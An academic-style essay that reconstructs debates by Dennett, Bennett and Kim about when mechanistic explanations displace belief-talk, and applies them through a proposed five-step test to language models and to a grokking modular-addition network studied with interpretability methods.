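### Dennett's complaint against Skinner

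Skinner's students watched a pigeon learn to turn in a clockwise circle and described it as expecting or hoping for food. Skinner told them they had observed no expectation or hope, since the pigeon turned because food had followed its earlier turns. Dennett (1978), in the *Brainstorms* essay *Skinner skinned*, accepts that this account explains away the pigeon's apparent expectation or hope. He objects to Skinner's further assumption that every scientific explanation of behaviour would do the same to beliefs and desires.

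Dennett thinks Skinner was right that a finished psychological explanation can't rest on words like "recognise" and "want", because they presuppose the intelligence that psychology has to explain. Suppose we ask the designer of a chess computer why it moved its knight, and he says it recognised that its opponent could not counterattack without losing a rook. This explains why the computer made the move, but not how a machine could recognise anything. Psychologists can still use these words, as long as they don't treat them as the end of the explanation. Geneticists did the same when they worked for years with the idea of a gene as whatever transmits a trait, before anyone knew what a gene was.

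Finding the mechanism does not make a description in terms of meaning or belief false. Dennett describes people who used to say that a computer can't really think because all it can do is add, subtract, multiply and divide. By the same reasoning, it can't really multiply because it only adds very fast, it can't really add because it only opens and closes switches, and it can't control the switches because electric currents do. This reasoning implies that the computer can do nothing of interest, although it guides rockets and beats people at chess. Dennett makes the same point about the colour of a flag, which is red, white and blue even though its atoms have no colour.

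Dennett argues that Skinner's explanation unmasked the pigeon because it was simple. If Skinner had presented his students with hundreds of pages about complex inner mechanisms, they would have concluded that the pigeon was pretty smart. It was easy for Skinner to assume, mistakenly, that every mechanical explanation unmasks, because he had studied simple behaviour in simple animals and all his well-tested explanations did so.

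Skinner had more difficulty explaining human behaviour. A man who has never met a robber hands over his wallet when someone points a gun at him. No past reward taught him to do so, and earlier threats might have taught him, if anything, to say "I'm sorry, I take it all back" instead. He wants to stay alive and believes that handing over the wallet is the way to do it. Skinner has to assume, without any record of it, that something in the man's past resembled a robbery in whatever respect matters. This assumption explains no more than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

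Dennett does not say how simple an explanation must be to replace a description in terms of meaning or belief, or which part of the explanation must be simple. The pigeon argument works only if the mechanism that operates when the behaviour occurs is simple, like the keyword rules in ELIZA. It is not enough for the process that produced the mechanism to be simple.

### Two black boxes

Scientists might also know every detail of a mechanism and still be unable to explain what it does. Dennett (1992) tells a fable about this in *Two Black Boxes*.

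A copper wire connects two large boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Whenever anyone presses *a*, the red light flashes, and whenever anyone presses *b*, the green light flashes. The amber light never flashes. After a few billion trials, the scientists studying the boxes want to know what passes through the wire. They guess that one button sends a low voltage and the other a high one, but they find that every press sends a different string of 10,000 bits (ones and zeros).

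The scientists open box B and find an ordinary computer with an enormous program and database. It performs a few billion operations on each string and ends with a 1, which turns on the red light, or a 0, which turns on the green. They can trace every step, and when they resend an old string they get the same light. But the amber light almost always comes on when they change a string from A, even by one bit, or make up a string at random.

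So the scientists have a complete causal account of every flash they have examined. They still cannot predict which light a new string will turn on without running it through B or working through B's operations by hand. They cannot list the result for every possible string either, because the number of possible strings has 3,011 digits. Box A doesn't help, because it contains a different computer with a different program, which uses a clock at each press so that it never sends the same string twice. About once in a billion presses, *a* produces a green flash or *b* produces a red one, and nobody knows why.

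Then Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, arrive. Each had spent years on an "expert system", a database of facts about everything from baseball to biology, with a program that derives further facts. They grew bored and built the boxes as a toy. When someone presses *a*, Al's machine picks a sentence that it has stored or derived as true, translates it into English and sends it in ASCII, a standard code that represents characters as bits. Bo's machine translates the sentence into its own language, checks it against its own database and flashes red if it is true. When someone presses *b*, Al's machine sends a false sentence and Bo's flashes green. Bo's machine flashes amber if it receives anything other than a well-formed English sentence, which is why tampering almost always produced amber.

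Now anyone can make a red string by encoding "Whales don't fly", or a green one by encoding "New York is the capital of Spain". This also explains the rare exceptions, which are sentences on which the two databases disagree.

The scientists' trace explained why this particular string turned on the red light, but not why all the strings from button *a* do so, which was the regularity they had set out to explain. Dennett grants that some extremely complicated description of bit patterns must pick out exactly the red strings. But he claims that only a description in terms of meaning does so compactly enough for people to understand it and produce new examples. He adds that this difficulty is not unique to meaning, since it would be just as hard to say what physical property unites all the sounds that English speakers hear as an "r".

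The philosophers in the fable can say at most that a red string is a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes", and that nearly all of B's beliefs are true. Red does not quite mean "true", because the data bases contain some errors and B cannot take very long sentences. The fable also does not show that B understands anything. Dennett says it would make no important difference if Bo himself sat in the box, since his brain is also a mechanism. Searle would answer that the sentences in the data base got their meaning from Al and Bo. The fable does not settle that dispute, but even someone who says that B only acts "as if" it judged sentences has to talk about what the sentences mean to predict the lights.

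The scientists are also less resourceful than real ones. Characters, words, grammar and the data base lie between bits and truth, and a patient team could find parts of B's program that deal with each. Dennett later revised the story so that A fills the rest of each string after the full stop with random bits. In that version, the team could change one bit at a time and discover that only the beginning of each string matters.

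The blogger jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, applies the fable to language models. If someone trained a language model to predict the lights and it became good at this, the most likely explanation, on this view, would be that it had learned to decode the sentences and compare them with what it had stored about the world. Jacktlab argues that ordinary language models must do something similar. A small version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and trained on 15,000 billion tokens, nearly 1,900 per weight. It cannot have stored all that text word for word, so it must have compressed it. This is a good argument that the model is not a giant lookup table, but a weaker one that the compression works by meaning, since a summary of which words tend to occur together is also a compression. Researchers would have to examine the model to find out how its compression works,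 whereas in the fable Al and Bo tell us what is in their boxes.

### When is a pattern real?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) offers a general criterion for whether a higher-level description picks out something real. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, so a viewer sees five black bars. We could send the picture to someone dot by dot, using 900 bits, or send the rule, which is much shorter. If nine dots break the rule, we can add a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so the list adds only about 90 bits.

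Dennett says that a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone can find that description. He takes the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series random if nothing much shorter than the series itself will specify it.

As the errors increase, the saving shrinks. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming each of the 225 exceptions takes about 2,250 bits, more than listing the whole picture takes. A code that exploits the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones needs only about 730 bits for the exceptions, so the bars are still real by Dennett's criterion. If half the dots are wrong, no code that starts from the bars saves anything, and the pattern is gone.

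Dennett's larger example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Some small groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid, and others, called eaters, destroy gliders. In principle, one could build a working computer from such parts. It would need about ten trillion cells, and at a millimetre per cell the screen would be three kilometres across.

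Suppose such a computer is playing chess. Anyone who applies the rule can predict every cell perfectly. But an observer who realises that it is playing chess can ask what White's best move is, and so avoid working out trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Dennett calls this way of predicting, in which the observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, the "intentional stance". The observer will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine. Dennett thinks it is worth accepting some errors to avoid so much calculation, and that people make the same trade-off when they predict that someone will duck if a brick is thrown at them.

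Dennett's criterion allows two people to find different patterns in the same data, one simple with many errors and one complicated with few. If both can make money by betting on what comes next, Dennett sees no ground for saying that either is wrong. So his criterion can't tell us when a mechanical description has made a richer one unnecessary. "The thermostat wants the room to be at 68 degrees" meets the criterion because it is much shorter than a record of everything the thermostat has done. A short description of the thermostat's switch meets it too, so to choose between them we have to compare the two descriptions with each other.

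### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, made that comparison the basis of a rule. He calls it the unity condition. We may explain a system's behaviour by its beliefs and goals only if two things hold for some range of that behaviour:

- A single account covers the range, by saying that the system did each thing because it thought this was the way to reach a certain goal.
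- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the same range.

A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70. We can also say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but the mechanical description covers everything this one does without mentioning goals. Bennett concludes that the goal description is false, even if it is interesting to think about.

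Bennett's other example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly. It seems natural to say that the chameleon wants the fly and thinks this is how to get it. Then suppose we learn that one fairly simple mechanism connects the fly's position with the tongue's direction. Bennett expects thoughtful people to say "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes the naturalness of this response as evidence for his condition.

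Different sights, smells and sounds can set off an animal that hunts rabbits, and it may run, dig, swim or keep still. Each episode has its own physical explanation, which may be deeper than anything we could say about the animal's wants. But no single physical explanation covers all these episodes without also covering the rest of the animal's life. "It wants food and does what it thinks will get it" does cover them, and it lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit somehow.

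Applying the condition requires finding what the occasions for the behaviour have in common. If they all share a particular smell, a mechanism probably explains the behaviour. If they share only the fact that each gives the animal evidence that some action would bring food, a purely mechanical description will leave out what they have in common. The comparison has to be based on what the animal detects, which may differ from what we observe. For example, we may see many different signs that a creature is frightened, while the animal reacting to them detects a single smell.

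ELIZA fails this test because the sentences that get a given reply from it share a keyword. The strings that turn on box B's red light share no simple arrangement of bits, so B does better. Bennett would still deny that B has beliefs, because in his view a believer does what it thinks will bring about what it wants, and B doesn't want anything.

We can also use the condition to choose between two descriptions that both mention the mind. For example, a monkey gives a warning cry when a leopard is near. If it cries only when this would send the other monkeys up a tree, we need only say that it wants them to climb. To say that it wants them to *believe* there is a leopard, we would need it to cry in situations where the others could use that information in various ways, and those situations would have to have nothing simpler in common. Bennett doubts that any nonhuman animal will ever meet this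 standard.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), Bennett points out that Dennett often relies on something like this condition. Dennett had written that confirming a "much too simple mechanical explanation" does count against the richer account. Bennett wanted him to make this an official doctrine, which would have stopped him from taking the intentional stance towards thermostats. The unity condition is more precise than Dennett's appeal to simplicity because it requires the mechanism to cover the same behaviour.

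The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature might have only one way of catching flies. Bennett's condition would then make any explanation of its hunting in terms of belief and desire spurious, which Peacocke thought was wrong. Bennett replied that "only one way" could mean two things. If the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, he sees no strong reason to credit it with thoughts. If it makes one kind of movement in response to many different kinds of clue, it does look thoughtful, but then no single mechanism covers all the clues, so it meets his condition. This answers the objection for the second kind of creature, but for the first Bennett has only his intuition against Peacocke's.

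Donald Davidson thought the condition implied that an animal could stop counting as having beliefs because a scientist made a discovery. Bennett answered that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anyone knows about it.

A more serious difficulty is how to count mechanisms. Bennett accepts that the condition is a matter of degree and that two mechanisms may share most of their parts, so a critic could call any system one big mechanism. Bennett blocks this by requiring a mechanistic generalisation to connect one kind of input with one kind of output, allowing for a few adjustable quantities such as the position of the fly. "The model multiplies matrices" doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves out which inputs lead to which outputs.

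Unity alone does not give an explanation, as Bennett shows with an example. Joe hates about forty cities, each for a different reason, and by coincidence they are exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. This unites his hatreds but gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. Similarly, an animal might by chance have many mechanisms that bring it food. To explain its behaviour by its desire for food, we need a reason why it has mechanisms of that kind. The reason may be that natural selection kept them because they brought food, or that a designer installed them for that purpose. It may also be that the animal learns from experience, and so will find further ways to get food. In each case, seeing some of the mechanisms gives us grounds to expect others.

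### Kim's exclusion argument

Bennett concedes that every single episode has a complete physical explanation. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that someone who concedes this can no longer say that beliefs and desires cause anything. Beakley (2000), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, describes him as the most thorough advocate of the worry that physical properties leave mental ones with no causal work to do. Philosophers call the view that mental properties do no such work "epiphenomenalism". In outline the argument runs as follows:

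1. Suppose that a woman's thirst causes her arm to reach for a glass.
2. The movement also has a complete physical cause in her brain and muscles.
3. Her thirst is not the same property as any physical property, since creatures with quite different brains could be thirsty too.
4. An event does not have two complete and independent causes, except in unusual cases, as when two assassins' bullets hit a man at the same moment.
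5. The physical cause therefore leaves nothing for the thirst to do.

Kim also applied exclusion to explanations. *Kim on Causal Exclusion 2* quotes his general principle that an event cannot have two or more complete and independent explanations. If he is right, Dennett's real patterns and Bennett's unified accounts are convenient summaries of causes that lie elsewhere.

Dennett first told the story of the two boxes in an impromptu response to Kim's talk at Harvard in November 1990. In a note, he offers it as his answer to the charge of epiphenomenalism. Some philosophers in the story say that the link between button *a* and the red light isn't causal. Others reply that pressing the button causes the flash as surely as turning the key starts a car. Nobody would have doubted this if the wire had carried high and low voltages, and a roundabout route does not make the link any less reliable.

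That is a good answer to someone who denies that the button causes the light. But Kim can accept that it does and still ask whether the truth of the sentence causes anything that the bits do not already cause. The fable leaves that question open. Marczuk (2011), in *Dennett's Account of Mind versus Kim's Supervenience Argument*, concludes that Dennett's account of the mind does not avoid this problem.

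Kim's principle applies only to independent explanations, which gives Dennett a better reply. The two assassins act separately, and either could have killed the man alone. But when B judges a sentence to be true, the judgement consists in what the program does with the bits, so the two explanations are not independent. Kim could answer that the judgement is then just a physical process under another name. Dennett can accept that about each particular judgement, because he holds that every mental event is some physical event. He needs the description in terms of meaning to reveal what these events have in common. Whether that is enough to make meaning a *cause*, or only part of a good explanation, remains in dispute. Bennett chose to leave causes out of his account.

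Kim's argument doesn't support denying beliefs to language models while keeping them for people, because it starts from a complete physical cause, which human actions have too. It also seems to threaten Dennett's example of the "r" sound, since each recognition of an "r" has a complete physical cause. *Deflating Deflationism* notes that many philosophers would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than give up the idea that wants cause actions. It quotes Jerry Fodor as saying that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, practically everything he believes is false.

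### Two conditions on debunking

*Deflating Deflationism* examines what an explanation of a language model's behaviour would have to do to discredit talk of its mind. Some critics argue that the model's history or construction rules out a mental state. They might say, for example, that pain needs a body and a language model only multiplies matrices, so it can't be in pain, however it behaves. The paper calls these exclusion arguments, although they have little to do with Kim's. The critic must show both that the mental state has the claimed requirement and that the model doesn't meet it. Both steps are difficult. Cognitive scientists still disagree about whether consciousness needs a body. Bender and her colleagues hold that a language model has no model of its reader's state of mind, but training on human ratings rewards answers that people prefer, which might lead a model to learn to represent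 what people want.

Other critics argue that a mental state is superfluous, because something simpler already explains the behaviour. A model writes that it feels sad because its training text is full of people who say so, and no sadness is needed to explain this. Kim's reasoning is closer to this second type. *Deflating Deflationism* sets two conditions that a superfluity argument must meet:

- **Competition:** accepting the debunking explanation requires us to reject the one in terms of mental states.
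- **Better explanation:** the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

It is harder than it looks to show that a mechanical explanation competes with one in terms of meaning or belief. Most people think that neurons can explain a person's action even when the person also acted for a reason. A critic who says that matrix multiplication replaces explanations in terms of a model's beliefs has to explain why neurons do not replace explanations in terms of ours, or accept that they do. Facts about training often do not compete with such explanations either, since predicting the word that follows "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic.

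According to the paper, reports of conscious experience may be different. Training on text that contains many such reports could teach a model to produce them whether or not it had any experiences, so in this case the two explanations plausibly compete.

To argue that their explanation meets the second condition, critics usually appeal to parsimony, since it does without mental states. Parsimony can decide between two explanations only if they are otherwise equally good, and often they are not. ELIZA's rules meet the condition easily, because we can use them to predict how ELIZA will respond to sentences nobody has tried. "It multiplies matrices" is true of a language model whatever it writes, so it gives no reason to expect one answer over another.

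*Deflating Deflationism* uses the example of the Sally-Anne task, a test that psychologists give to children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. If a language model passes because it can keep track of what people believe, it should also do well on other tasks that need this ability. The paper argues that a different hypothesis, that the model matches superficial patterns in the text, predicts that it will fail when someone changes small details of the story. A critic may credit the debunking explanation with this prediction, but the model would be predicting tokens and multiplying matrices whether it matched such patterns or kept track of Sally's beliefs.

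## How can Dennett's distinction be turned into a test for claims about language models?

Dennett never set out a procedure for deciding whether an explanation is greedy. The test here is a reconstruction that combines his definitions with Bennett's unity condition and the two conditions on debunking. Cranes are part of the history of a design, but many claims about language models concern how a finished model runs, when its weights no longer change, so the test also has to connect the two.

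### How a model came about and how it runs

"It's nothing but next-token prediction" can be a claim about the model's history, that training it to predict the next token was enough to produce its abilities. It can also be a claim about how the model operates, that predicting tokens is all it does when it answers a question.

Both questions can have true answers at once. *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) illustrates this with a thermostat, an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If someone asks why the boiler just came on, the answer is that the room cooled and a metal strip coiled, closing a circuit. Dretske called this a triggering cause. If someone asks why a cold room should turn on a boiler at all, the answer is that an engineer put the strip there because its shape varies with the temperature. This is a structuring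 cause. In a language model, gradient descent takes the engineer's place. We can know how a part got there without knowing how it works, or vice versa.

The historical claim is greedy if it leaves out cranes, which here are structures that formed early in training and sped up later learning. The operational claim is greedy if it leaves out a level of organisation that determines which outputs the model produces.

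Debunking also works differently on the two readings. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) argues that descriptions of a system at one moment, given at different levels, usually complement each other, whereas facts about its past can compete with such descriptions, as with the model that writes that it feels sad.

### Five steps

1. State the behaviour and what it is being contrasted with.
2. Name the level that "nothing but" refers to, such as the training objective, the output of one token at a time, or the arithmetic.
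3. Ask whether a description at that level predicts which new inputs the model will handle well and which it will get wrong.
4. Look for structures between that level and the behaviour. Check by intervention that they matter, and check that training produced them.
5. Ask whether the structures support the richer description of the behaviour or displace it.

The contrast comes first because, as Grzankowski notes, citing the philosopher James Woodward, a good explanation shows why one thing happened rather than another. Asking why the model answered 37 rather than 38 is different from asking why it answered 37 rather than refusing to answer.

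Low-level descriptions can do well at the third step. *Deflating Deflationism* discusses the trouble language models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters. From this we can predict that the model will have trouble with spelling but not with saying what strawberries taste like. The description "it predicts the next token" gives us no basis for either prediction.

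Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early twentieth century, illustrates the last two steps. When someone asked him for seven times two, he tapped his hoof fourteen times. Investigators put blinkers on him, removed the crowd, changed the handler and brought in questioners who did not know the answers. They found that his success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reacting to people's unintended cues. This explanation replaces "he can multiply", since it accounts for all his successes and also predicts when he will fail.

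Whether an account of the mechanism can replace a richer description also depends on the words in that description. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* uses the example of people with aphantasia, perhaps 4% of the population, who report little or no mental imagery. They still do well on tasks that most people do by rotating an object in their mind. We say that they do these tasks without imagery, which suggests that "imagery" refers to a particular way of doing them. The paper calls such concepts "deep" and argues that "belief" and "desire" are "shallow", meaning that they place few demands on the mechanism. A discovery about a model's mechanism could therefore rule out pain, a deep concept, without ruling out belief.

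### Four verdicts

The test can end in one of four verdicts:

- **Sound reduction:** the explanation accounts for the contrast, includes every structure that makes a difference to it, and leaves the richer description true.
- **Greedy reduction:** the explanation leaves out a structure that makes a difference, and so fails to account for the model's successes or failures.
- **Sound debunking:** the simpler explanation covers the same behaviour as the richer description and predicts its limits better, which shows the richer description to be false or idle.
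- **Skyhook:** the claim credits the behaviour to an ability that supposedly no simpler process could have built.

The test applies to individual claims, so two claims about the same model can receive different verdicts. An ability that nobody has yet explained counts as a skyhook only if the claim rules out an explanation. If nobody has done the interventions, there may be no verdict.

### A network that learned to add

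Researchers can carry out all five steps on a very small network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues did most of this work for a network that learned modular addition. Later research has corrected part of their account.

Modular addition wraps around, like adding hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Their single-layer transformer read two numbers and an equals sign, then gave a probability to each of the 113 possible answers, so it was literally a next-token predictor. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

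By about 1,400 passes through the training data, the network had memorised all its training pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for thousands of passes, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

The network answered unseen sums correctly after 14,000 passes but not after 1,400. Saying that it was "just minimising its loss" does not explain this difference, because that was equally true at both times. The network already fitted its training pairs after 1,400 passes. It could have fitted them equally well by memorising them or by learning a general method, so we cannot tell from the fit which it had done.

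Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) isolated this effect in a simpler network with a 31-hour clock. They chose a stretch of training in advance and repeated the experiment 20 times. Throughout that stretch, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs climbed from zero to above 90%. Their training rule takes steps of a fixed length even when the slope of the loss is tiny, so the weights keep moving while the loss is nearly flat. Ordinary training may not separate training loss from accuracy on unseen pairs so cleanly.

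#### The method inside the network

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network treats each number as a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a lies at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network's input weights hold the cosine and sine of this angle, and later parts of the network combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

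sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

One circle is not enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one, which scores 1. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we add the five scores with equal weight, the correct answer gets 5 and the answer that is off by 8 gets about 1.4. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes this as doing clock arithmetic on several circles at once, each turning at a different speed.

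A regular pattern in the weights could be a by-product that does no work, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network and measured the loss:

| Intervention | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything from the output scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the five frequencies from the neurons' contribution to the output | 5.27 |

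A network that gave all 113 answers the same probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73. Removing the five frequencies therefore makes the network do worse than guessing, while removing everything else makes it do slightly better than before. In four other networks that started from different random weights, the frequencies differed but the interventions had the same effects.

#### How training produced it

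Nanda and colleagues also removed the final network's five frequencies from earlier versions of it. In the earliest versions, this made little difference. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it increasingly reduced performance on the training pairs, although performance on unseen pairs had not yet improved. The network was building the general method while the memorised answers still interfered with its output. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped when training removed the memorised answers.

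Without weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the network memorised its pairs and the general method never formed. The only substitute that worked was dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the pattern of frequencies forms.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the frequencies come from. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all the frequencies. The frequency that starts out largest, with its input and output weights best aligned, grows faster than the others until it dominates the neuron.

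A defender of the slogan can reply that the network was minimising its loss plus a penalty on large weights, and that this total did distinguish the two solutions. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, turned this reply into a proper explanation. Memorising requires larger weights with each additional training pair, whereas a general method needs the same weights however many pairs there are. There should therefore be a critical number of pairs below which memorising needs smaller weights than the general method. They predicted that a network that had already learned the general method would lose it if they continued training it on fewer pairs than this. They also predicted that a network trained on close to the critical number might end up with a mixture of the two. Both happened, and one network trained near the critical number settled at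 83% accuracy on unseen pairs.

This is a good explanation in terms of training, but it refers to two different circuits and compares their efficiency, so it no longer explains the behaviour as "nothing but minimising the loss".

#### The verdicts on this network

All four verdicts apply to claims that someone might make about the network that Nanda and colleagues studied.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
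|---|---|---|
| Training with weight decay favoured a general method because it achieves a low loss with smaller weights. | Sound reduction | It connects the method to the training process and keeps both. |
| It gets unseen sums right because it minimises its loss, and there is nothing more to explain. | Greedy reduction | It leaves out the five frequencies, without which the network does worse than guessing. |
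| After 1,400 passes it could not really add and had only memorised its pairs. | Sound debunking | Memorisation explains its perfect training score and its failure on unseen sums. |
| After 10,000 passes it had a flash of insight that no gradual process could produce. | Skyhook | The method had been forming for thousands of passes. |

We can't call the circuit a crane on this evidence. Training produced it, but Nanda and colleagues did not show that it sped up any later learning.

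An experiment by He and colleagues provides another case of sound debunking. Their network added numbers on a 23-hour clock. At the end of its memorising phase, it failed on sums it had not seen in either order but got the mirror images of its training pairs right, so if it had trained on 3 + 5 it could also answer 5 + 3. The network did not have to learn that order doesn't matter, because it was designed to add the representations of the two numbers together before doing anything else, which makes 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 the same input.

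#### What later research corrected

Nanda and colleagues thought the network multiplied sines and cosines to find the point at the combined angle. Another team named this method the "Clock" and reported that some networks used a different one, the "Pizza", which averages the two points and so lands inside the circle. In late 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, examined many networks of both designs, including ones the other team had published. It found that both designs add the points together, and concluded that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

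The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, but it gets closer to the centre as the points move apart. At any one frequency, the network therefore gets a weak signal for some pairs of numbers. These pairs differ from one frequency to another, which is another reason for the network to use several frequencies.

The correction replaces the account of how the network combines its two inputs, but leaves the circles, the frequencies and the results of the interventions in place. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence about which structures mattered but were wrong about part of how those structures worked.

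### Is "a probable continuation" one mechanism?

Bennett's unity condition rules out explaining behaviour by beliefs and goals when a single mechanism, linking one kind of input to one kind of output, can explain it. Someone could object that language models have such a mechanism, since they always produce a probable continuation.

But in the addition network, 37 is the correct continuation for 113 pairs, including 0 and 37, 1 and 36, and 100 and 50. Each number from 0 to 112 appears exactly once as the first member of such a pair, so the first number alone gives no information about the answer, and neither does the second. The pairs have nothing relevant in common except their sum modulo 113. The explanation "it emits the probable continuation" covers them only because working out what is probable already involves the arithmetic.

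The same applies to language. "Paris" may be the probable next word after a question about the capital of France, a description of the Eiffel Tower or a story about a couple who miss their train at the Gare du Nord. Each of these texts, given what it means, is evidence that "Paris" comes next, though they need not have a phrase in common. "Emits a probable continuation" therefore resembles "does what it thinks will get it food", which unites the hunting animal's varied behaviour by what its evidence supports. It does not describe a simple mechanism of the kind Bennett found in the thermostat.

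This removes an obstacle to crediting language models with beliefs, but it does not show that they have any. A model might handle many cases with separate shallow rules, such as one that puts "little" after "Twinkle twinkle". Bennett also requires a believer to act for a goal, and producing probable continuations does not show that a model has one.

The addition network clearly fails his condition. It uses one method to add every pair of numbers, just as the chameleon uses one mechanism to aim its tongue at a fly, wherever the fly is. The evidence supports saying that the network computes the sum, but not that it believes the answer is 37.

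### How many levels are there?

The test concerns the levels between a simple process and a behaviour, and a critic may object that nobody knows how many there are. The best-known scheme, from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982), has three. The computational level describes what a system does and why, the algorithmic level describes the procedure it uses, and the implementational level describes how its physical parts carry out that procedure. In human temperature sense, the computational level is detecting when the surroundings are too hot or too cold, the algorithmic level is comparing the firing rates of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells, and the implementational level is the particular nerves and brain regions that do this.

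*Three frameworks for AI mentality* places next-token prediction at Marr's computational level and matrix multiplication at the algorithmic level. But both descriptions remained true of the addition network throughout training, even though its procedure changed from memorising to combining points on circles. "Matrix multiplication" is too general to identify the procedure a network follows, so it leaves most of the algorithmic level unspecified.

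Other philosophers divide a system into mechanistic levels, where each whole is one level above the parts whose organised activity makes it work. A heart is above its valves and muscles, which are above their cells. The number of levels depends on the system. In the addition network, neurons that share a frequency form a group, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14, and these groups make up the whole network.

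Researchers can also find a more abstract level than the ones they started with. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that networks with quite different circuits follow one general strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups support. If this description is right, the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the size of the clock, which McCracken and colleagues confirmed across several designs.

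Marr's levels and mechanistic levels divide the network differently, but the test can be applied to either. A level counts if it supports generalisations and interventions of its own. The groups of neurons meet this standard because removing their frequencies destroys performance, and the abstract strategy does because it predicts how many frequencies a network will use.

Failing to find a level is weak evidence that it does not exist. Networks that learn modular multiplication once seemed to use a dense mixture of frequencies that nobody could interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been analysing them with a tool suited to addition. Discrete logarithms turn modular multiplication into addition, as ordinary logarithms do for ordinary multiplication. When the analysis uses discrete logarithms, a small set of frequencies appears.

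A critic may also object that any explanation can be accused of skipping a level, because there is always more detail. The account of the addition network, for example, leaves out the transistors in the computer that ran it. So anyone who calls an explanation greedy also has to say what difference the missing level makes.

Work by He and colleagues shows how an accuser could establish such a difference. The neurons in their network used a standard function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. After training, they replaced this function with others. The network still got every answer right with the absolute value or the square. Accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers, when they used the cube or left the number unchanged. An explanation can therefore leave out the exact function without skipping anything that matters here. It does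 skip something if it ignores what the successful functions have in common, which is that part of their response is the same for a number and its negative.

The answer can change with the contrast we want to explain. We can explain why the network gets unseen sums right without saying whether it uses the Clock or the Pizza, because its accuracy depends on the frequencies in either case. But to explain why it gives a weaker signal for numbers that lie far apart on the circle, we have to include the averaging of the points, because that is what weakens the signal.

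## How much does the training objective explain by itself?

Nobody has analysed a large language model as thoroughly as Nanda and colleagues analysed their addition network. But an explanation in terms of training can still be useful if it predicts what a model will get right and wrong. The deflationary side has two good explanations of this kind, one about which tasks are hard for models and one about why models make things up.

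### From the objective to the errors

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) borrows a method from biology. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which relies much less on buried seeds. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this. A language model develops by predicting the next word of internet text, which researchers call autoregression. From this, McCoy and his colleagues predicted that a model would do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

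Their reasoning uses Bayes' rule. To find the most probable output for a given input is to find the output that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output)

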